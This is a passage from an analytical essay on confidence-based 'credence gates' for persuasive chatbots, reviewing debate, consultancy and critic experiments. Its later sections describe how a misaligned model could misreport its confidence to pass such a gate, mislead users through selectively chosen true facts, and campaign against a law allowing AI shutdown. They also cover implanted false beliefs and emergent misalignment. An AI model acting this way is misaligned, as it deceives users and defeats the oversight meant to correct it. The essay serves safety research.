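In the first, 192 people answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered it again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly beforehand, got exactly three of each person's four right.

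The conversations raised the probability people gave to the model's answer from about 53% to 81%. People were right 71% of the time afterwards, which was better than before but below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

People found the right answer in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. By the formula above, their overall accuracy implies that they ended up with the right answer in only about 82% of the cases where the model was initially right. Compared with the model's initial accuracy, they gained about 9 percentage points by correcting its errors (0.25 × 0.38) and lost about 14 by abandoning or never accepting its right answers (0.75 × 0.18).

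Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see how people avoided the model's error. In 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail if a model's false beliefs were consistent with one another. A gate that estimates credence from repeated answers lets through the errors a model makes every time, so it may leave users with the errors they are least able to catch.

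In the second study, people had more time and could use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without other AI systems.

The research made recruits more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second group, who earned a $15 bonus for each of 45 questions they got right. Recruits' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they retained some ability to tell them apart. But they were right about 74% of the time, no better than if they had copied GPT-4.

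The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that people may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever a search confirmed any claim supporting it. For example, a mistaken legal argument can quote a real statute accurately but misapply it. Someone who looks up the statute and finds the quotation will trust the argument more, even though the error is in how the argument applies the statute.

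Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The lists did not improve accuracy. Domain experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to guide a non-expert usefully.

Ten other people did the same task with web searches and no AI. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had read GPT-4's arguments. The arguments may have lowered the best researchers' accuracy, but ten people are too few to establish this.

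### When the listener disagrees

Most of those participants knew little about the questions, whereas *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied people who already had opinions. The researchers recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each person judged a claim, discussed it with GPT-4o for three rounds, then judged it again. The researchers assigned the side GPT-4o argued for, so this was an ordinary consultancy. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

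| GPT-4o's position | Person's first verdict | Conversations | Share who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49% |
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

The first two rows are the closest match to a gated model arguing with someone who disagrees. GPT-4o corrected 75% of the people who had been wrong, and it talked 51% of the people who had been right out of the truth. If the model is right in a share *q* of its disagreements, the net share of people it moves to the right verdict is

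0.75*q* − 0.51(1 − *q*),

which is positive when *q* is above about 0.40. If misleading someone is three times as bad as correcting someone is good, *q* has to be above about 0.67. A model that is right on 90% of all questions can fall short of that, because it is right in only half of its disagreements with a user who is equally accurate. In 100 such disagreements, GPT-4o's success rates would mean about 37 people corrected and 25 misled. If sincere errors are more persuasive than assigned ones, the second number would be higher.

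Debates between two copies of GPT-4o, one on each side, led people to give up a correct verdict much less often than consultancies did. Among people with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Among people with sceptical views, there was no reliable difference between the two formats. Across both groups, people who started out right but unsure gave up the correct verdict in 41% of consultancies and 12% of debates, while those who started out right and confident gave it up in 27% of consultancies.

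People with mainstream views who were wrong at the start and stayed wrong became more confident, by about 20 points after a consultancy and 10 after a debate. A model that argues for a false claim can therefore do harm without changing anyone's verdict, by making people who already believe the claim more confident in it. Across all participants, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates, while someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

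The licence version would add effort to such conversations, and an older experiment suggests that this effort would help wrong answers more than right ones. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), consultants argued for assigned answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. They drafted as many as 16 versions of each argument, and another model selected the most persuasive. As the consultants became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones.

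Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending right answers, so selection had more room to improve their defences of wrong ones. That explanation may apply less to a sincere error, because the model defends it as readily as a truth. But if any of the effect remains, the licence helps false claims more than the net-shift formula implies, since the formula gives true and false claims the same benefit from extra effort.

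### Whether a critic repairs the damage

The usual reply to these results is that the listener should also hear from someone other than the model. Kenton and colleagues tested this by adding an opponent that always argued for the other answer. Judges then caught far more of the first model's errors, but they also accepted somewhat fewer of its correct answers.

Suppose that adding an opponent raises the share of wrong answers people reject by *d*, and the share of right answers they reject by *c*. Overall accuracy improves only if

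(1 − *a*)·*d* > *a*·*c*.

For a model that is right 90% of the time, *d* has to be more than nine times *c*. The more often the model is right, the less doubt an opponent can cast on its right answers and still meet this condition.

An opponent who must always disagree will do so even when the model is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, replaced the opponent with a critic that could agree or disagree. A model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a judge decided whether the solution was right. In one condition, called open consultancy, the judge heard only that model. In the other, the judge also heard the critic, which was the same kind of model. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract visual puzzles, and software could check every solution.

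Judges who heard only the first model agreed with it more, whether or not it was right. In three of the five model pairings, adding the critic cut judges' rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 points without much changing their rate of rejecting right ones. In the other two, it made no significant difference.

The table shows how much the judge's score changed when the critic joined. The score averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The last two columns come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict. They show how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of just summarising what it had heard.

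| Model arguing and criticising | Judge | Problems | Change in score, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
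| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions:

- The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone.
- The judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check, rather than as testimony to weigh against the first model's.

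Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. Five pairings are also too few to rule out that some broader difference in ability explains the pattern. The critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pairing, including the two unsuccessful ones, so that advantage alone isn't enough for success.

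Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, judges who also read the later rebuttals reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second independent advocate did not close the gap. A specific reason for doubt, such as an input on which the program failed, did help.

The successful judges ended up within 3 points of the critic's accuracy, so they also adopted its mistakes. When the critic was wrong, it had usually approved a wrong solution rather than invented an objection to a right one. A critic of this kind seldom persuades a judge to reject a correct solution, but the judge still accepts wrong solutions when the critic makes the same error as the first model.

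### People may gain more than models do

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and model judges on factual claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued either alone or against another copy of itself. The researchers assigned the sides, as in ordinary consultancy and debate. Each human judge took part in only one consultancy or debate.

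| Judge | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Accuracy could hardly have risen, because the consultant was wrong half the time, but the extra confidence was unjustified. Debate improved accuracy significantly, but the people in the debates started about 10 points below those in the consultancies, so the final difference of 9 points is a safer estimate of the benefit than the 16-point gain.

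Among the models in the table, debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 and significantly harmed Gemma. Its effect on Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant, though consultancy made that model significantly less accurate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it.

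That is mildly encouraging for chatbot users, who often ask about things they don't know. But someone who can't tell which of two arguments is better gains little from hearing both. After a debate, people were correct about 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. A group discussion after the debate made no further difference to accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues found a smaller benefit with a model that was usually right. In their first study, half of the participants read an argument for each answer before talking with GPT-3.5. They did better than the other participants when the model's initial answer was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. The probabilities they gave also had worse Brier scores, because the arguments made them less willing to trust a model that was right on three out of four questions.

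### What an ordinary conversation lacks

A person talking to a chatbot normally hears from one model and no critic. A developer could easily add a critic but could rarely confirm that either of Elasky and colleagues' conditions holds.

To show that a critic judges better than the listener, the developer needs questions with known answers and a measurement of how well the listener does alone. Tests for programming tasks provide both. A dispute about whether a higher minimum wage will reduce employment in one town has no agreed answer, and the developer doesn't know how much the user knows about the town. On subjects where the user is the expert, the critic will fail the first condition because it won't judge better than the user.

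The critic also has an advantage in code and puzzles that it may lack elsewhere. It can work through a program line by line and find the fault, even if it could not have written a correct program itself. A wrong date or drug dose has no comparable steps to check. If the model has learned the wrong dose, another copy of it will probably remember the same one and approve the answer. A different, stronger model may help, but models from different companies also share many errors.

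People in Recchia and colleagues' second study were paid, had 20 minutes per question and could check answers on the web, but they still became more confident in wrong answers. Most chatbot users will spend less time and won't be rewarded for finding a mistake. Like the two unsuccessful judges, they may treat the critic's objection as one more opinion.

Reliable evidence makes checking easier. In Khan and colleagues' debates, software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only verified ones. The researchers expect debate to work poorly without a similar check, because a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story the judge couldn't refute. A chatbot can link to its sources, but users have to open them and decide whether they support the conclusion.

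Alternatively, the software could do the checking instead of the user. Before the model argues, the software could send its claim and reasons to a critic, and have the model work through any objection before it replies. If the objection held up, the gate would lower the model's effort. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that one round of criticism would be enough, which would limit the extra computation, but nobody appears to have tested this arrangement with people reading the model's arguments. Like a second model with a veto, the critic should be able to lower the model's effort but not raise it, because these critics' most common mistake is approving a wrong answer.

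## What happens when the model has bad aims

The consultants in those experiments argued for wrong answers by mistake. A misaligned model has aims that its developers and users didn't intend, and these may include getting people to believe something false. The effect of a credence gate then depends on how the model's aims relate to its beliefs.

Suppose a parliament is considering a law that would let inspectors switch off AI systems they find unsafe, and a popular chatbot has acquired the aim of defeating the law. The chatbot tries to convince users that the law would make AI more dangerous, when it would make AI safer. The gate could be operating in any of four situations.

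| Situation | Credence in "the law would make AI more dangerous" | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| The model's beliefs are accurate | 0.06 | Stops the model from arguing for the claim, but not from choosing true facts that suggest it |
| Its beliefs have shifted along with its aims | 0.94 | Lets the model argue |
| Someone who controlled its training implanted the belief | 0.94 | Lets the model argue |
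| It argues about values instead, for example that nobody has the right to switch off an AI system | Unclear what a number would measure | Depends on the rule for value claims |

### Accurate beliefs and bad aims

The gate works best against a model whose beliefs are accurate. If the model has a credence of 0.06 that the law is dangerous, the gate does not allow it to argue that claim, however good a case it could write. This blocks a deliberate falsehood without anyone having to find out the model's aims.

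That protection depends on measuring the model's belief in a way the model can't control. A model that intends to deceive can answer "0.95" when the gate prompts it for its confidence, and can repeat that false answer fifty times if it recognises the question as a test. Asad and colleagues detected deception well from models' own reports of low belief, but a model that controlled what it reported would defeat that method. Activations are harder for a model to fake, although optimising a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable.

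The model can also mislead users without stating anything false. Suppose twenty true facts bear on whether the law would make AI safer. Twelve of them are each twice as likely to hold if it would, and eight are each twice as likely to hold if it wouldn't. A user who starts at 0.5, hears all twenty and treats them as independent should multiply the odds by

2¹² / 2⁸ = 2⁴ = 16,

which gives a credence of 0.94 that the law would make AI safer. If the model mentions only four of the eight unfavourable facts, and the user takes them for a fair sample, the odds become 1 to 16 and the credence falls to 0.06.

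A gate that checks the overall conclusion could stop this, as it could have stopped GPT-4o's paltering about conspiracy theories. But GPT-4o's conclusion was easy to identify because the model had been assigned a theory to promote. A model with its own agenda doesn't have to state a conclusion. It can mention the cost of inspections when a user asks about electricity bills, then mention an inspector's blunder to the same user a week later. Neither reply contains an argument about the law, so the gate has nothing to check. To notice the pattern, a developer would have to compare many replies and count how often the facts favour each side.

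Some conclusions that serve the model's bad aims will also be true. Of the thousands of claims the model is sure of, it could choose to argue only for the few dozen that make regulators look incompetent. Each would pass the gate because the model believes it, and the licence version would let the model argue for them harder than usual. The gate also can't make the model speak, so if a user doesn't support the law because they wrongly believe it has no chance of passing, the model can leave the mistake uncorrected.

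### Beliefs that shift along with aims

A misaligned model might also believe the falsehoods that suit it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this by comparing models that play a role with models trained into broad misbehaviour.

For the role-play, they gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fifteen characters, ten of them historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They used four methods, from light to heavy:

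- a prompt describing the character;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed in the conversation;
- fine-tuning, which is further training, on 300 answers written in character;
- Open Character Training, which trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself.

The researchers produced the misbehaving models through emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They mainly used examples of bad medical advice. After this training, 6% of Llama's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none. The rates for two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, were 10% and 12.6%.

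The role-play tests used false statements the character would have believed and others, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. For the misaligned models, the statements covered 13 categories, including denials of historical atrocities, endorsements of the people responsible, and neutral topics for comparison.

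Sturgeon and colleagues then measured belief in three ways. They scored each statement with a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They put a claim into the model's earlier reply, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by it. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model used the claim in its reasoning. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

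| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, fine-tuned on 300 answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 0.28 is for claims about historical atrocities, which rose the most, while the percentages beside it cover all 13 categories.

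Role-play changed what the model said far more than what it represented as true. With a prompt alone, Llama adopted the character's identity every time the researchers asked about it. But in an example from Sturgeon and colleagues' summary, when they challenged the model fine-tuned to play Darwin about the aether, it withdrew the claim while staying in character, replying that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The model defended 65% of the true statements that its characters would have accepted, so it did not give way on everything.

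One misaligned model had asserted that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities was a reasonable decision with no harmful consequences, and it repeated the sentence almost word for word when challenged. General stubbornness doesn't explain this, because the misaligned Llama defended its falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), while the original models defended truths more often. The misaligned Qwen3 8B defended 43% of its falsehoods and 21% of truths, and its probe score for claims about atrocities rose by 0.15.

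The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either. Characters trained with the same method and number of examples as the misaligned models still shifted less. Training Qwen2.5 14B on insecure code instead of medical advice also raised its probe scores for claims about atrocities.

Open Character Training fell in between. It made Llama defend its character's errors about as often as the misaligned model defended its own, but moved the probe less. It also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Deep enough training can therefore turn role-play into something closer to belief.

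The role-play results are encouraging for the gate. A model can assert falsehoods fluently while its activations still represent them as false, and a probe could then stop it from arguing for them. Less reassuringly, Lampinen and colleagues found that probe readings could reverse during long conversations, though they used a different model and much longer exchanges.

The results for emergent misalignment are worse, because the probe's score moves in the same direction as the model's behaviour. Whether a falsehood would pass depends on its starting score. In Llama, the false claims that historical characters believed scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, presumably because they sound plausible. If such a claim rose by 0.28, it would reach 0.66, closer to the average truth than to the average falsehood. A claim that started at 0 would reach only 0.28, and the probe would still classify it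 as false. A developer would also have to convert these scores to probabilities.

Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. The probes were also trained on plain facts and might measure something else in plausible falsehoods. When the researchers presented known facts in a chat format, the probe ranked them well at a late layer of Llama (0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing) but no better than chance at some earlier layers. For some categories of harmful claim, the probe score hardly rose even though the misaligned models strongly defended the claims.

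The probe and the challenge test agreed, but only weakly. In the fine-tuned role-play models, claims with a probe score one standard deviation below average had about a 7% chance of being defended, compared with 27% for claims one standard deviation above. A gate that relied on either test alone would make many mistakes.

Misalignment training also changed the truth direction. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the directions before and after training was about 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The researchers therefore fitted a new probe to each trained model, though the old probes showed rises at least as large. A developer who used a probe in a gate would have to refit and retest it after every round of training.

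The experiment doesn't show how often a misaligned model would volunteer such claims, because the researchers wrote them into its replies. The model also faced only one challenge, which was mild. And a model that gives harmful answers after learning from bad medical advice isn't necessarily pursuing a goal. The results show that harmful training can change a model's beliefs as well as its behaviour, but not that a model with a settled aim would come to believe whatever served that aim.

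### Beliefs someone has implanted

The bad aims may belong to a person instead of the model. A supplement company could train a model to believe that the company's tablets prevent colds, add a credence gate, and truthfully advertise that the model argues only for what it believes.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply training can implant false beliefs. Their most successful method was fine-tuning a model on tens of thousands of machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treated a false claim as true. They tested this with 24 false claims of varying plausibility, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

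The models used the implanted claims in practical tasks, such as writing software for an oven. They also mostly stuck to the claims when the researchers warned them that they had just learned something false and asked them to answer from common sense. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to change the trained model's mind. The trained models often argued back, citing supporting details from the documents. A credence gate would allow this kind of sincere, forceful persuasion.

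When the researchers implanted claims in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, no method of making it reason longer consistently weakened its belief in them. It rarely changed an answer it had reached early in its reasoning. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but it still answered 450°F.

Plausibility made a large difference. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text. So the claim about the tablets would be much easier to implant than the claim that colds don't exist.

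Ordinary truth probes also scored most of the implanted false claims as true and the original facts as false. Slocum and colleagues then designed a stricter test in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims and searched for any direction that would separate truth from falsehood on subjects left out of the search. The test identified most of the false claims, but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. The search also needed labelled examples of other implanted falsehoods, which someone inspecting another company's model would not have.

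Someone who can only write the model's prompt has less power over its beliefs. Prompts did fool the ordinary probes, but the models often abandoned the claims under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make prompted beliefs hold up better by training a model, on a few hundred documents per claim, to treat facts in its prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the beliefs still didn't withstand several turns of objections. A gate that measures credence in a fresh context would exclude such a prompt anyway. The gate therefore gives some protection against a business that writes instructions for someone else's model, but very little against whoever trains the model.

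Comparing the model's credences with those of other models is more promising. If an earlier version or another company's model gives the claim about the tablets a credence of 0.1 and this one gives it 0.95, an inspector has a reason to look at the training data. The comparison fails if the other models learned from the same planted documents.

### Training that rewards belief

A gate could even create false beliefs that nobody intended. Suppose a developer trains a gated model to persuade, rewarding it for each point that users move towards its claim, and ordinary effort moves them 10 points. The gate allows no argument when the model's credence in the claim is below 0.5, half the ordinary effect between 0.5 and 0.9, and ordinary effort or more above 0.9.

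| Credence in the claim | Reward with no gate | Reward with the limit version | Reward with the licence version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A gate makes the reward rise with the model's credence in the claim, whereas without one the reward is the same whatever the model believes. Training tends to preserve changes that raise the reward, so a gate creates pressure for the model to become surer of the claim. This would be a case of what Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. Both versions of the gate create this pressure, but the licence version adds to it at the top of the scale, where a mistaken model already does the most harm.

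Even if the developer doesn't reward persuasion on purpose, training on user ratings has a similar effect if users give higher ratings to conversations that persuade them.

Some human evidence makes the argument more plausible. The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves partly because it helps them deceive others, since someone who believes a falsehood shows fewer signs of lying. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested whether having to argue for a position changes what people believe. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random and give teams 15 minutes to prepare.

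By the end of that preparation, debaters were already more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, they were asked whether more than 35% of people surveyed in the UK thought the Schengen Area did their country more harm than good. Debaters also became more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The evidence that debaters gave more money to charities aligned with their side was weak.

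Neither an hour of hearing the opposing arguments nor raising the prize for accurate answers from 5 to 50 euros removed the effect, although the researchers could not rule out that the larger prize reduced it modestly. More experienced and successful debaters shifted less in their factual beliefs, but no less in their confidence. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to preparation, because debaters work harder to find arguments for their own side and don't fully allow for this afterwards.

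Believing one's own case also seems to help in persuading others. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side received higher scores from the judges. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), by two of the same researchers, describes an earlier experiment in which people became more confident about their performance on an intelligence test when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. Raising people's confidence also made them more persuasive.

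Extending the results on debaters to language models is an inference. A debater changes their mind within minutes, but talking to a user doesn't alter a model's weights, so lasting changes would have to come from training. People also gain from self-deception because listeners might otherwise notice the lie. In a gated model, the gate replaces the suspicious listener and penalizes disbelief automatically. Slocum and colleagues show that training can install false beliefs, but they used documents, not a reward for persuasion. None of these experiments tested how training a model to persuade through a credence gate affects its beliefs.

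Other training would push against false beliefs, because a model that holds one will tend to do worse on tasks where the truth matters. This should protect facts that are connected to many others, such as the law of gravity, better than isolated ones, such as whether one brand of mattress outlasts another. The most profitable falsehoods may concern isolated facts, which would make them the easiest for a model to come to believe.

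A developer could reduce the risk by adding the gate only after training has finished, and by not using conversations from the gated model to train the next one. The developer could also record the model's credence in commercially or politically useful claims before and after each round of training, and treat a rise without new evidence as a warning.

### Claims about values

The chatbot that opposes the inspection law doesn't need false factual beliefs. It could know that the law would make AI safer and still argue that nobody has the right to switch off an AI system. If the gate gives this claim a reading of 0.95, it's unclear what the number measures.

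A model's credence in a moral claim could be the probability that the claim is true, if there are moral facts, or the strength of the model's approval, or a prediction that people would agree. With the last of these, the gate would promote popular opinions. A gate that measured credence by how often the model repeated an answer would have given credences close to 1 to the moral opinions in Carro and colleagues' study, but such agreement shows only that a model's opinion is stable, not that it is right.

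Calibration doesn't help either, because checking it requires known correct answers, which disputed questions of value don't have. The formula for the net shift towards the truth has the same problem, because it depends on the model's accuracy.

Truth probes are trained on statements about cities and other settled facts, and nobody knows what their scores mean for statements about right and wrong. Some of Sturgeon and colleagues' test statements mix factual claims with moral ones. The sentence about Pol Pot contains the false claim that the evacuation had no harmful consequences and the judgment that it was reasonable. If its score rises, the model may have changed its view of the facts, its values or both. A change in values can't fully explain their results, because denials of atrocities, which are mainly factual, were also among the statements whose scores rose most. Slocum and colleagues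 implanted only factual claims and note that value beliefs remain untested.

A developer could split claims that mix facts and values, and apply the gate only to the factual part. The model could argue at ordinary strength about how many people died in the evacuation. For disputed value claims, it would give reasons on request but not press them, regardless of the reading. Many claims, such as "inspections treat small companies unfairly", are hard to split because they depend both on what inspections cost and on what fairness requires. The rule also has to stop the model from campaigning for its own moral views without forcing it to pretend that every moral question is open. The model should still be free to say that mass murder is wrong, for example.

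Even a well-intentioned developer who is careful about truth could cause lasting harm by locking in present assumptions. Someone has to decide which statements count as true when fitting a probe or testing calibration. If a Victorian developer had used the scientific consensus of 1882, the probe would have classified as true the claims that the aether exists and that continents don't move. A gate built on that probe would have restrained anyone who argued for continental drift. Moral assumptions are harder to correct because no later measurement settles them.

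A widely used model could also reinforce its own assumptions. If it moves many people towards its views, they write text that reflects those views, and the next model learns from that text and becomes more confident in them. The gate would then let the next model argue more firmly, although no new evidence had appeared. The licence version speeds up this cycle. The limit version slows the cycle only for claims the model doubts, so it can still hold back a correct minority view.

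### How far a developer can rule out bad aims

A developer might accept these risks if it could first establish that the model's aims are good. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a detailed case of this kind for the company's models. It argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

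METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

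Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They were assessing catastrophic harm, which is much more severe than the harm of a chatbot misleading people about a law.

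A model's limited ability is less reassuring when the harm comes from persuasion. AI systems already persuade people better than champion debaters do in text conversations, so a misaligned model with an audience and a reason to mislead people could do damage without any new skill.

The licence version therefore depends on an assurance about the model's aims that developers can't yet give. If a misaligned model believes its own falsehoods, the licence makes it argue for them harder than it would without a gate. The limit version leaves such a model as persuasive as it would be without a gate, and still restrains a model that knows it is lying. The limit version can still do harm by rewarding false belief during training or by leading users to assume that a gated model must be trustworthy. Developers can avoid the first problem by keeping the gate out of training, and reduce the second by telling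 users that the gate checks the model's beliefs, not its aims.
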